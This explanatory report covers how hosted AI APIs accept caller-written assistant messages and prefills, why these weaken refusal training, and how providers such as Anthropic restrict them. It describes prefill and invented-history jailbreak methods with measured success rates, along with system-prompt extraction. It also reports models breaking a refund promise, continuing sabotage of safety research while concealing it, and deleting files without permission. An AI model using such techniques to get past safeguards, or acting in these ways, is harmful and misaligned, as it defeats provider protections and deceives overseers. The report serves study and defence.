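# Assistant-role messages in hosted AI model APIs: how providers accept, check and restrict them

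## How a hosted model receives assistant messages

Most companies that build products on large language models do not run the models themselves. They send requests to a hosted API (application programming interface) and pay by the amount of text sent and returned. Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI and Google all sell access this way, while keeping the models' weights, the numbers a model consists of, on machines they control. A request normally contains a whole conversation, including messages labeled as the model's own earlier words. The caller supplies both the text and the label of those messages. Software needs this to carry a conversation from one request to the next, but it also lets whoever controls the request attribute to the model sentences it never produced.

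The word "user" can mean either the developer or the end user. The developer is a customer of the provider, the company that hosts the model. The developer's program calls the API, and the end user is the person who uses that program. When a pupil types a question into a homework app, the pupil is the end user and the firm that makes the app is the developer. The pupil's words reach the provider only inside a request that the firm's program puts together. A hobbyist who calls the API from a laptop is both developer and end user.

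### Roles, and why the caller resends the answers

A message in these APIs is a data object with two main fields, role and content. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference for its main interface, gives `{"role": "user", "content": "Hello, Claude"}` as the simplest case. The user role is for what the model should respond to. The assistant role is for the model's output, and any message in a request with this role is an assistant message. Google calls this role "model". The system role is for standing instructions, such as answering in French.

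Anthropic puts the standing instructions in a field separate from the list of messages, and its newer models also accept a system message partway through the conversation. OpenAI's published format for its open-weight gpt-oss models (models whose weights anyone can download) has five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The developer role is for the developer's instructions, and the tool role is for the results of outside programs that the model can ask the caller to run. When instructions conflict, the roles take priority in the order listed, so an instruction in an assistant message ranks below one from the end user.

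Requests contain assistant messages because the APIs are stateless, which means the server keeps nothing from one request to the next. OpenAI's *Conversation state* calls each text generation request "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the API as stateless by default. A model's weights do not change between requests either, so anything that should influence the next answer has to be in the next request.

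Take a conversation from its beginning. The first request contains one message, the end user's question. The answer comes back, the developer's program stores it, and the second request contains three messages: the question, the answer under the assistant label, and the follow-up. At the tenth question the program sends nineteen messages, nine of them assistant messages. Between requests, the only copy that counts is the one in the developer's hands, and the developer can shorten it, correct it or rewrite it. (Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their own servers, which changes this picture.)

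Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude and that they can write their own. In November 2026, Anthropic called these "synthetic assistant messages". This report uses "invented assistant message" for any assistant message that the model didn't write or that somebody edited afterwards. The term doesn't imply bad intent, since plenty of ordinary software depends on such messages.

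### From a list of messages to one sequence

A language model takes in all the speakers' messages as a single sequence of tokens and computes which token is likely to come next. Tokens are words or fragments of words, each represented by a number. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* emphasizes that all language models work this way, including those trained for chat. A chat template is the fixed format that turns the labelled list of messages into that sequence.

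OpenAI's documentation uses a knock-knock joke as an example of a hand-built conversation history. The request contains three messages: "knock knock." with the role user, "Who's there?" with the role assistant, and "Orange." with the role user. The assistant message is part of the sample code, and no model generated it.

A server might use a template like the one in Hugging Face's guide. That template opens and closes each message with special tokens, which are entries in the model's vocabulary reserved for marking structure. For each message, it writes the opening token, the name of the role, a line break, the content and the closing token. With this template, the joke becomes a single sequence of tokens in which "user" precedes "knock knock.", "assistant" precedes "Who's there?", and "user" precedes "Orange.", with a closing token after each message.

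The template then ends the sequence with one more opening marker and the word "assistant", an addition programmers call the generation prompt. The model produces the token that best follows, which should be the first word of "Orange who?". The server appends that token to the sequence, runs the model again for the next one, and stops when the model produces a marker that ends the turn. The developer receives the text between the generation prompt and that marker.

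Only the last few tokens determine whose turn it is. Hugging Face warns that without the generation prompt, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

Templates vary a good deal. Hugging Face compares two chat models that different teams trained from the same base model, Mistral-7B. One puts instruction tags around the user's messages and leaves the assistant's unlabeled, while the other labels each message with its speaker. Using one model's markers with the other would make it perform drastically worse, because a model learns its template during training.

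The exact templates for closed models are mostly unknown. In *Chat Templates*, asimovaddendum partly blames the confusion of formats on the largest developers, who document theirs poorly. We therefore have to infer part of what happens inside OpenAI's or Anthropic's servers from published cases. This inference is fairly safe because OpenAI designed the gpt-oss format to mimic its hosted interface, and in that format, too, generation begins straight after an opening marker and the word "assistant".

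### When the last message is a partial answer

A request could keep the joke's three messages unchanged and then end with a partial assistant message that contains only the word "Orange". Developers call a final, partial assistant message like this a prefill.

For an unfinished assistant message, the template writes the opening marker, the word "assistant" and the content "Orange", but leaves off the closing marker. It adds no generation prompt, because an assistant turn is already open. (Hugging Face's library returns an error if a programmer asks it both to leave the message open and to add a generation prompt.) The sequence therefore ends on "Orange", inside the assistant's turn, and the next token is very probably "who". The text before the final message is unchanged, but generation starts one word into the assistant's answer instead of at its beginning.

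This works because the server generates text by appending each word the model produces to the sequence and running the model again on the result. If a model that goes straight to its answer had produced "Orange" as its first word, its next input would have been the same sequence the prefill creates.

Anthropic's example of a prefill uses a multiple-choice question about the Latin name for the ant. The caller ends the request with an assistant message that reads "The answer is (" and limits the reply to one token. The API returns only the continuation, the letter C, so the developer's code has to join the two pieces. The prefill prevents the model from writing an introductory sentence before the letter. Anthropic accepts such requests only on Claude 4.5 and earlier models, and returns a 400 (invalid request) error on later ones.

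### Tool calls and reasoning

The complete earlier turn "Who's there?" and the partial final turn "Orange" are both plain text. Assistant turns can also contain items that the model produces for a program to handle, and the caller has to send these back too.

Tool calls are the older kind. In Anthropic's example, a developer declares a tool that looks up share prices, and a user asks how the S&P 500 is doing today. The model outputs a structured block containing the tool's name, the ticker symbol to look up and an identifier. The developer's program looks up the price and puts the result, "259.75 USD", in the next user message under the same identifier. Because the API is stateless, the request that delivers the result must also include the call, as part of an assistant message. The caller therefore writes the record of the model's actions as well as its words.

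The other sort is reasoning. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the provider may return a record of these steps, called a reasoning block, for the caller to send back on later turns. In the gpt-oss format, which is public, each assistant message belongs to a channel: "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for most tool calls, and "final" for what the end user should see. The model generates the channel name first, immediately after the word "assistant".

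OpenAI advises developers to drop old reasoning once the model has given a final answer, but to keep it during a tool call, because the model may have stopped partway through its reasoning and need the earlier part to continue. Anthropic similarly requires developers using its hosted models to return reasoning blocks and tool calls unchanged during tool use.

Callers of hosted services often cannot read the model's reasoning. OpenAI can return it encrypted for the developer to append to the history. In Anthropic's sample response, the reasoning block has empty text and a long signature, which lets the provider check that it produced the block. Open models have no such restrictions. Hugging Face documents an option to prefill the reasoning field, which makes generation start inside the reasoning. If the caller prefills the ordinary content instead, the reasoning is closed first and the model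 continues the visible answer.

### From the written transcript to labelled messages

Anthropic's first public interface, Text Completions, gave callers even more control over the conversation. It took a single string, in which the developer wrote the entire transcript with "Human:" or "Assistant:" before each turn. The string ended with "Assistant:" so that the model would write what came next. Developers therefore did the formatting that a chat template does. They put standing instructions before the first human turn and could add a prefill after the last "Assistant:".

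According to Anthropic's *Legacy API*, the server made small corrections to the string, such as removing trailing spaces, and then checked whether the transcript had the expected form, starting with a human turn.

In late 2023 Anthropic announced the Messages API, in which the caller sends a list of labelled messages and the provider adds the role markers. Its stated reasons were that developers easily made subtle formatting mistakes, especially when a program assembled the prompt from pieces of user input, and that a structured request would make room for features such as function calling. Raw-string prompts also carry a security risk. *openai's chat markup language* (edwardzjl, 2023) preserves a copy of OpenAI's description of its own early template, in which OpenAI warns that user input can insert role markers into a raw string, much as text typed into a web form can corrupt a database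 query. A structured list keeps the content separate from the markers.

OpenAI also moved from one prompt string to a list of messages. Anthropic's Messages API left beta in February 2024, according to the date in NewReleases' *github anthropics/anthropic-sdk-python v0.16.0* (2024). Anthropic then retired the models from the old interface's period, with Claude 1 and Claude Instant ending in November 2024 and Claude 2.0 and 2.1 in July 2025, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. Anthropic's *Create a Text Completion* lists the old text completion endpoint as deprecated, while the *Release Notes* of UiPath, whose automation software had relied on it, treat it as retired since at least April 2026.

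After the change, callers could still write the assistant's side of the conversation. Anthropic's guide for developers making the switch has a section headed "Putting words in Claude's mouth", which advises them to make the last message an assistant message. Since October 2024, Anthropic has also merged consecutive messages with the same role instead of rejecting them, and the first message no longer has to be the user's.

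### A label is not a signature

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its template makes the source of each piece of text explicit to the model, particularly the boundary between human and AI text. This is true only to the extent that the caller labels the text honestly. A developer's program writes "assistant" into the role field, the server checks that the request has a valid form, and the template converts the label into markers. An ordinary text message has no field for evidence of its origin, so the model receives the same tokens whether it wrote "Who's there?" on an earlier turn or a programmer typed the line.

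A model trained on chats can learn to treat text differently according to the role marker in front of it, because the markers are part of the token sequence. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, argues that because all the text arrives joined together, models cannot consider the source of tokens at all once they start processing them. This slightly overstates the problem, since the model can use the markers. But a marker shows only the role that the caller assigned, so the model cannot tell from it who wrote the text.

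OpenAI's early document recommended putting examples of the desired behaviour, such as an English sentence and its French translation, in system messages named "example_user" and "example_assistant". A model can use these names to distinguish the invented examples from the real conversation. If a developer presents the same examples as ordinary user and assistant turns, they no longer carry that label.

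The developer can always write assistant messages, since the developer's program composes the request. Whether an end user can write them depends on the application. An end user cannot if the program keeps the history on its own server and puts everything the end user types into the user role. But if the browser stores the history and sends all of it back with each question, an end user with modest technical skill can alter it before it reaches the server. Some applications even provide a button for editing the model's replies, or pass on whatever list of messages they receive.

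These cases look alike to the provider. The request arrives with the developer's credentials, and Anthropic does not require the field that identifies the individual end user. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let a platform or reseller declare which of its customers each request is for, so that Anthropic can restrict that customer without cutting off the whole organisation. A profile does not record whether the customer, the developer or the model wrote a given assistant message.

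## Why invented assistant messages change what a model says

Because an assistant message reaches the model as the same tokens whoever wrote it, an invented one affects the next answer just as a genuine one would. It does so by changing the probability of each possible next token:

P(next token | request, text so far)

The vertical bar means "given". The request is everything before the current assistant turn, including the standing instructions and all earlier messages. The text so far is what the current turn already contains.

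The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. A prefill removes the early factors from this product. The caller supplies the opening tokens, so the model doesn't have to generate them, however unlikely it was to do so. Every later token is then conditioned on them, just as if the model had generated them.

### A worked example

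Suppose a provider has trained a model to refuse a certain request. Suppose also that every reply opens as either a refusal or an answer, and that a reply which opens as a refusal never turns into an answer. The percentages below are made up.

| | The model picks the opening | The caller supplies the opening of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the reply opens as an answer | 1% | 100% |
| Chance that it goes on to answer after that opening | 95% | 95% |
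| Chance of a complete answer | 0.95% | 95% |

The prefill makes the unwanted answer a hundred times as likely, although the model's weights are the same in both columns. The caller changed the first row, which provided nearly all of the protection.

Suppose instead that training gave the model a 5% chance of breaking off and refusing at each token of an answer. The chance of getting through 60 tokens without a refusal would be about 5% (0.95^60), so supplying the first few tokens would achieve little. The effect of a prefill therefore depends on how far into an answer the refusal training extends.

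### How deep refusal training goes

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured how far into a model's output safety training changes its predictions, and their explanation is now the usual one. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they call safety training shallow if it changes the model's predictions mainly for the first few tokens. In the extreme case, training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at one. The probability of the whole answer is then zero, so the model passes any ordinary test, but a caller who supplies the first token gets the rest of the answer.

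The researchers tested two small open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, each in a base version and a version its maker had trained to chat and to refuse harmful requests. They paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers and ran both versions of each model over the same text. At every position in the answer, they compared the two versions' predictions for the next token using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, which means that well into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model predicted much the same continuation as the base model.

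In a second experiment, the researchers did the reverse and started the base models' answers with the opening words of a refusal, such as "I cannot". The share of instructions that got harmful answers fell from 68.6% for the Llama base model and 85.4% for the Gemma base model to between 1% and about 16%, depending on the model and the wording. A base model has already learned from ordinary text that the start of a refusal tends to be followed by more refusal. Safety training can therefore get most of its result by making such openings likely. The trained models opened with a stock refusal phrase in about 96% of cases.

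Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to how companies train models. When people write example answers for a model to imitate, they don't write ones that begin to comply with a harmful request and then refuse. Companies also train models by scoring the models' own answers. A model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never begins a harmful answer, so this scoring rarely penalises what would follow such a beginning.

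When a prefill supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama model went on to give harmful output in 42.1% of cases, up from near zero. With 40 tokens the rate was 57.0%, so the first five accounted for most of the increase. After the researchers trained the model further on refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer, the rates fell to between 2.8% and 4.5%. That drop is the best evidence that shallow training causes the weakness. The percentages are a poor guide to current closed models because they come from small open models of 2023 and 2024.

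Later work supports the account. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured three models position by position, over up to the first 128 tokens of 200 unwanted answers. Between positions 20 and 100, a staged training programme suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training. Models trained this way also resisted prefills better. The paper attributes the resistance to the deeper suppression, which is plausible, though a different training programme may also change other things.

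Safety training is shallow in its effect on a model's output, but information about harm is present inside the model long after the first few tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant turn into the middle of an answer and examined the model's internal state at that point. A simple classifier could tell harmful text from harmless text there, and it did so more cleanly the further the answer had run. The signal was far weaker at the ordinary tokens of the answer, and the model makes little use of this information when it simply continues an answer.

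### Complete turns earlier in the conversation

A caller can also invent complete assistant messages earlier in the conversation and let the model write the final turn. The model then generates its own first token, so it can again open with a refusal. In this case, the invented text affects the response through the "request" part of the formula.

Invented assistant messages act as examples that a model tends to follow. If nine earlier answers each consist of a single line of JSON, the tenth probably will too, and developers rely on this when they put sample exchanges into a conversation. Models also tend to stay consistent with what earlier assistant messages say, because in the text they learn from, a speaker who has taken a position or made a promise usually stands by it.

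In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have said earlier. They used harmless questions, where refusal training plays no part. Each of the 1,527 questions offered two options, such as indie games or blockbuster games, and was put to each model in seven wordings. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it chose the same option every time. They then inserted an assistant turn that argued for the other option, and had the user ask for one final answer.

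Judging by the published figures, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual option, or at least hedged, in about a third of trials. In the other two-thirds, one invented message changed a choice that the model had made seven times out of seven. Prefilling roughly the first 25 words of the answer had a stronger effect, with Opus 4.5 moving back towards its usual option in fewer than one trial in five.

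When models abandoned the position in an invented message, they mostly did so without identifying the message as foreign. With invented earlier turns, Opus 4.5 departed from the supplied position in 28% of trials while still saying, when the researchers asked, that it had written the text. Across all eight models in this experiment, the odds of a departure were between 6.5 and 32.4 times higher when the supplied text argued against the model's usual option than when it argued for it. A model's existing tendencies and the invented message both affect the probabilities of what it writes next, and in these tests the strength of the tendency mattered more than whether the model recognized who wrote the message.

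Some models can find clues in the text about who wrote it, even though the role label gives none. Wang and colleagues replaced single assistant turns in 2,772 test items built from existing conversations, and asked 14 models about them. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of original turns from replaced ones. But when the researchers only told the models to continue the conversation, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were the only ones that ever mentioned the replacement. Models will therefore rarely object to a false history, so an application can't depend on them to do so.

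### Who is harmed, and how

Researchers have mostly studied unsafe answers, in which the model produces material that its provider trained it to refuse, such as malicious code. The person who invents the message usually wants the answer, and the harm falls on somebody outside the conversation. Invented messages can also harm the developer, the end user or the provider, and the text involved can look innocent.

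An invented assistant message can lead to a false commitment in a customer application. Suppose an end user alters the history a shop's assistant works from, adding a discount the shop never offered. The assistant is then more likely to honour the discount. If it can issue refunds through a tool, the shop may lose money. Even if it can't, the shop has to deal with a written confirmation of an offer it didn't make.

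However, a promise in the history does not guarantee what the model will do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case from a simulated vending-machine business run by Andon Labs, an outside testing firm. The model had told a customer that it would refund $3.50 but had not paid. Its reasoning included the sentence "It's a small amount and I said I would", followed by several arguments for keeping the money. The model had made this promise itself, and an invented promise would be no more binding.

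Invented messages can also lead a model to reveal a developer's instructions. System prompts often contain material the developer would prefer to keep private, such as business rules or descriptions of internal tools. The model can repeat this material because it reads the system prompt. Often all that stops it is an instruction to keep the prompt confidential or a trained tendency to decline such requests, and an invented message can weaken this refusal as it weakens others.

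Finally, a transcript can make it look as if a model wrote words it never produced. Anyone who writes a request can publish the conversation afterwards, including the invented turns, and readers see only the label "assistant". SecurityWeek reported a dispute over whether Claude Fable 5 had written outputs that a researcher shared as examples of its writing. Anthropic determined that some of them did not come from the model. The dispute shows that people do question who wrote a transcript, but it is not evidence that anyone used invented messages, since an edited screenshot or text from another model could also have caused it.

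Asking a model whether it wrote an assistant message is a poor way to find out. Wang and colleagues showed models records of work on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, and asked whether the assistant turns were their own. Claude Opus 4.6 answered no for nearly all of them, including most of its own successful work. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini model were more likely to claim a record as their own when the work in it had succeeded. A model's answer about authorship partly reflects whether the text looks like good work or contains unusual formatting.

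### Measured rates on closed models

TrendAI's *Sockpuppeting*, a 2026 test by the security company Trend Micro, covered 11 models by its own count. It found success rates from 0.5% to 15.7% on the models that accepted a prefill. Several of those models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, were already old. System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, provide more recent evidence.

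For the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic had one model investigate another. The investigating model ran about 2,400 simulated scenarios, in which it could write the system prompt, play the user, fake tool results and insert assistant turns. A model then scored the transcripts. One of the scores, "full-turn prefill susceptibility", covers concerning behaviour after the investigator has inserted harmful turns written in the tested model's voice. Anthropic left partial final turns out of this score because outside callers can no longer send them to Opus 4.6. It described partial final turns as the more powerful technique, which agrees with the results on harmless questions.

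By this measure, Opus 4.6 was slightly less vulnerable than Opus 4.5. But the score is an average of grades, so it doesn't give the probability that an invented message will succeed. A few severe failures can produce the same average as many minor ones.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test run by external testers. They gave the model a work history in which the assistant had already taken small steps to compromise AI safety research, and checked whether it would continue. An early version continued in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The testers found no instance of Mythos Preview compromising research when the history contained no such steps.

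In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the attempt, its output didn't match its reasoning, which the testers took as a sign of concealment. This happened in 5% of such cases for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic said it was disappointed by the result but considered the weakness fairly narrow, because the model had become more resistant to invented text aimed at ordinary misuse, such as help with weapons. The testers also noted that this situation would arise in normal use only if a model began sabotaging research by itself.

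The result can also depend on where the supplied history came from. In another test for the same card, Anthropic took real coding sessions in which Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. It cut each session off just before that action and had both models continue. Mythos Preview acted destructively less often than Opus 4.6, but the size of the gap depended heavily on which model's sessions were used. A rate measured on one set of transcripts may therefore not hold for another.

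Some models also recognise when they didn't write the assistant turns in a history. When Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 histories of serious misconduct and then asked about them, it disowned the supplied turns in 88% of cases. They had no genuine examples of such misconduct by the model, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly disown its own turns. Recognising invented turns can make a model look safer than it is when a tester wants to know whether it would continue misconduct it had begun itself. This distorts the result less when the tester wants to know what an outside caller can achieve, because a caller's invented turns may give the model the same clues.

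Newer models are not always more resistant to prefilled text. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model resisted misuse better overall than Sonnet 4.6, but had a few minor regressions in susceptibility to prefilled text.

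## Refusing requests that end with an assistant message

Anthropic's server rejects any request to Sonnet 5 that ends with an assistant message, so callers can't write the opening of the model's answer. The server checks only the role of the last message, so rewording the text doesn't get around the restriction.

Every provider needs some rule for a request that ends this way, even if the rule is to allow it. In outline, the server does the following:

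```
if the last message is not an assistant message:
    open a new assistant turn and generate a reply
otherwise, depending on the provider and the model:
    reject:    return an error and generate nothing
    finish:    close the message, open a new assistant turn,
               and generate a reply
    continue:  leave the message open and generate from
               the point where it stops
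```

LiteLLM is a library that calls many providers' models in one format. *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, part of its documentation, illustrates the difference with a request in which the user asks who won the 2022 World Cup and the final assistant message contains only "Argentina".

If the server continues the message, the reply is " won the FIFA World Cup in 2022." The caller has to join the message and the reply. The reply begins with a space because models usually treat a space as part of the word after it. That is probably also why Anthropic returned an error for prefills that ended in a space.

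If the server marks the assistant message as complete, the model receives a conversation in which it has already answered "Argentina", then begins another turn, where it might repeat the answer in a full sentence. The request succeeds, so the developer gets no warning that the model started a new message instead of continuing the old one. A program that joins the two pieces could display "ArgentinaArgentina won the World Cup".

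If the server rejects the request, the caller gets no text from the model. Anthropic returns a 400 error with the explanation "The conversation must end with a user message." This wording is slightly stricter than the actual rule, since newer Claude models also accept a final system message. Programs send tool results in user messages, so a request that ends with a tool result passes the check.

The server cannot tell whether a final assistant message is a fragment or a complete answer, and Anthropic's check treats both as prefills. It therefore also rejects requests from programs that put an assistant message last by accident. A user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, described what looks like such a case in a forum post, *Bug*. Sessions with Claude ran normally for several turns and then failed with the prefill error. The user suspected that the tool had assembled the history wrongly.

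### From a required ending to a forbidden one

Anthropic's first interface, Text Completions, required every prompt to end with an assistant turn and returned an error otherwise. The Messages API made this ending optional, and for about two years Anthropic encouraged developers to use it.

In May 2024, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* described prefilling as a "unique ability" that developers had when using Claude, and claimed that a few prefilled sentences could greatly improve results where the model was performing badly. A later version, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, explained two common uses. An opening brace made Claude skip its introduction and write a JSON object, and a character's name in square brackets helped it stay in character during a long role-play. The guide's sample code asks Claude for its favourite colour and supplies the answer up to "it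 would be green because", so Claude is left to justify a preference that the developer picked.

On 15 January 2025, Anthropic extended prefilling to requests that use tools. That February, it introduced a reasoning mode called extended thinking with Claude Sonnet 3.7, but did not support prefilling in this mode. The two are hard to combine because a prefill starts the model partway through its visible answer, after the point where the reasoning should come.

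Anthropic ended support for prefilling on new models when it launched Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Its release note said in one sentence that the model does not support prefilling, and gave no reason. Requests with a prefill failed from the start with a 400 error, which Laravel News, a news site for web programmers, listed among the breaking changes in its launch report, *Claude Opus 4.6 adds adaptive thinking, 128K output, compaction API, and more*.

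Anthropic published no earlier warning about prefill in its release notes. It does give notice when it retires a model, and gave two months for Claude Opus 4.1. The February change affected only the new model, so a program that used prefills with Opus 4.5 kept working until its developer switched to the new model.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed on 17 February with the same rule, though its release note didn't mention prefill. In *Bedrock (Claude 4.6) 環境における pre-fill 廃止と代替手段の整理* (2026), a Japanese developer describes replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models from several companies. Code that had worked until then failed with a 400 error.

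Anthropic also refused prefills on Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered to invited organisations from April. It documented the 400 error in the release notes for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which launched on 9 June 2026.

The notice for Claude Haiku 5.5, dated 7 October 2026, is worded less firmly. Anthropic warned that prefill and several other things that worked on Haiku 4.5 "can each return a 400 error". Anthropic probably wrote "can" because the phrase covers the whole list, not because Haiku 5.5 accepts some prefills. The list includes settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. On other recent models, a temperature setting causes an error only if it differs from the default. Haiku 5.5 also falls under Anthropic's general rule that Claude 4.6 and later models reject prefills.

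Anthropic's documentation changed more gradually. By March 2026, the URL of the old prefill guide led to Anthropic's *Prompt engineering overview*, a general introduction. The Messages API guide still has a section on prefilling, which Anthropic has renamed from "Putting words in Claude's mouth" to "Prefilling Claude's response".

### Which Claude models still accept a prefill

In late November 2026, Anthropic listed 18 models in its API reference that had not yet reached their retirement date. Three of them accept a prefill:

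- Claude Haiku 4.5, which had no retirement date in the list.
- Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic plans to retire on 22 January 2027.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic planned to retire on 30 November 2026.

If Anthropic keeps to these dates, Haiku 4.5 will be the only model on the company's own API that still accepts prefills after late January 2027. Developers who rely on prefills will by then have had almost a year since the release of Opus 4.6 to change their programs.

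Outside researchers can't repeat prefilling experiments on current Claude models through the ordinary API, but a few older models remain available in other ways. Claude Haiku 3.5 stayed available on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud when Anthropic retired it from its own API in February 2026. Researchers can also apply for continued access to several retired models, including Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

### The reason Anthropic gives

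In *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers, Anthropic explains that its models have become more capable and better at following instructions, so most tasks that developers used prefill for no longer need it. The guide suggests a replacement for each of five uses, from setting the output format to resuming an interrupted answer. Structured outputs, the main replacement for setting a format, left beta one week before Opus 4.6 came out.

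This explains why dropping prefill would inconvenience few developers, but not what Anthropic gained by dropping it. The company could have kept the feature for those who still wanted it. The word "most" also implies that some uses still depend on prefill.

Anthropic may have wanted to stop callers from using prefills to get around refusals. This is an inference, since the guide does not mention misuse, but there is some support for it. The guide lists avoiding unnecessary refusals as one of five uses for prefills, so Anthropic knew that developers used them to change what the model would refuse. For this use, Anthropic says that Claude has become better at judging when to refuse. Its system card for Opus 4.6 also described partial final turns as a more powerful technique than complete invented ones.

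Another possible reason for the refusals is that prefill interfered with reasoning, which developers can't turn off on several newer models, including Fable 5 and Opus 5.5. Interference with reasoning can't be the full explanation, because Sonnet 4.6 rejected prefills even though it did not reason by default. Claude Opus 5 also rejects them, although developers can turn off its reasoning at most effort settings.

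Anthropic may also have removed prefill because it wanted to give callers fewer direct controls over generation. It later restricted other controls. Several of its models, starting with Opus 4.7 in April 2026, reject changes to temperature and related settings, and several, starting with Fable 5.1 in September, reject requests that force the model to call a tool.

One exception to the rule is relevant to all three explanations. Anthropic runs classifiers that can stop an answer partway through, and the developer can then retry the request on another model. With some of these refusals, the server issues a token, mainly to reduce the cost of the retry. If the developer adds one assistant message containing the partial answer, the token also allows the second model to continue it, even if that model normally rejects prefills.

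The added message must contain the text that the first model produced before it was stopped, and the rest of the request must stay the same. The same organisation and workspace must use the token within five minutes. By default, the server returns a 400 error for any mismatch.

So at least some of the newer models can still continue a partial message, and Anthropic blocks prefills by choice. It makes an exception when it can tie the text to a recent answer from one of its own models. This exception is consistent with a concern about invented text, but Anthropic might also have built it just so that interrupted answers could resume smoothly.

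### Other providers and the cloud resellers

Mistral and DeepSeek let developers explicitly mark a final assistant message as text to continue. In LiteLLM's format, the developer does this by adding `"prefix": true` to the message. LiteLLM lists Mistral, DeepSeek and Anthropic as the providers that support this, though Anthropic's newer models do not. It also has a function that reports whether a particular model accepts prefills. LiteLLM describes its own interface, so Mistral and DeepSeek may set further conditions for developers who call them directly.

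| Model and provider | Treatment of a final assistant message | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 and later, from Anthropic | Rejects it, except with a token from an earlier refusal | None |
| Claude 4.5 and earlier, from Anthropic | Continues it | None needed |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Continues it on Sonnet 4.5, rejects it on Sonnet 4.6 | None needed on Sonnet 4.5 |
| Claude on Google Cloud | Rejects it on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | None |
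| Claude on Databricks | Rejects it on Opus 4.7 | None |
| Mistral | Continues it if the switch is on | `"prefix": true` |
| DeepSeek | Continues it if the switch is on | `"prefix": true` |
| OpenAI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Google Gemini | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

OpenAI and Google are missing from LiteLLM's list, which suggests that they don't offer continuation as a feature. The list doesn't show whether their servers reject a final assistant message or treat it as finished. Trend Micro's testers counted OpenAI's GPT-4o among the models that accepted a prefill, but the server could have accepted the request and still treated the message as finished.

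If a program puts an assistant message last by mistake, a server that requires a switch won't silently extend it. But the switch doesn't stop a caller who deliberately prefills the model's reply, since the person who writes the message also sets the switch. Mistral and DeepSeek would gain less than Anthropic from refusing prefills, because both publish the weights of many of their models, and anyone who runs those models can choose how to treat the last message.

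Companies that resell Claude appear to follow Anthropic's rule. In March 2026, AWS's *Anthropic Claude Messages API* still showed a prefill that starts a JSON description of the model. On Bedrock, too, the outcome depends on the model, as the Japanese developer found. On Google's service, the error seems to come straight from Anthropic, because Anthropic's error message appears inside one of Google's in a user's log from June 2026, posted under the title *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*.

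Databricks, a data company that also resells access to Claude, looks at first like an exception. On the Databricks forum, cormierjohn reported in *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message* that a prefill to Opus 4.7 failed, and claimed that Anthropic's own API accepted such requests. A Databricks employee agreed, wrote that Databricks' software blocked the request before it reached Claude, and suggested sending such requests directly to Anthropic.

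That advice would not have helped with Opus 4.7, because Anthropic's API rejects the same request. The error on Databricks matched Anthropic's word for word. Databricks may well run its own check, as its employee believed, but with this model the developer would get the same error either way.

### Earlier assistant messages still get through

The rule blocks assistant messages only in the last position. Anthropic states that it does not affect them elsewhere in a conversation, so a caller can still send ten invented exchanges to Fable 5.2 as long as a user message follows them.

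A request can pass the check if a short user message is added to the end. *Append trailing user message* describes a setting that does this in Agno, a framework for building AI agents. When a conversation would end with an assistant message, the setting adds a user message that by default contains the word "continue". Agno turns the setting on automatically for Claude 4.6 and later models, so a developer may never see the error.

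The added message turns the assistant's text into a finished earlier turn, so the model chooses the first words of its reply and can open with a refusal.

In the earlier example, which used made-up percentages, a prefill raised the chance of a complete unwanted answer from 0.95% to 95%. If the server rejects prefills but the caller uses invented earlier turns to raise the chance of a bad opening from 1% to 10%, the chance of a complete unwanted answer is 9.5%. This is a tenth of the chance with a prefill, but still ten times the original chance.

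The effect of invented earlier assistant turns on the start of a reply depends on the model and the request. In Wang and colleagues' tests with harmless questions, a prefill swayed Opus 4.5 only somewhat more often than an invented earlier turn did. The gap may be wider for harmful requests, because refusal training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply.

The check does not change the model, so any weakness to prefills remains on servers that accept a partial assistant message. The check also does not depend on who wrote the message, so it rejects a request that ends with a genuine answer cut short by a dropped connection, and accepts one in which a user message follows a forged answer.

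## Signed reasoning and checks on earlier turns

Providers check the origin of one part of an assistant turn, the model's reasoning. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can return it in encrypted form and test it when the caller sends it back. Since September 2026, Anthropic has also used this test to detect changes to the conversation that came before the reasoning.

### How a server recognises its own reasoning

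A stateless server keeps no copy of a reasoning block to compare with the one that comes back, so it relies on a secret key. In outline:

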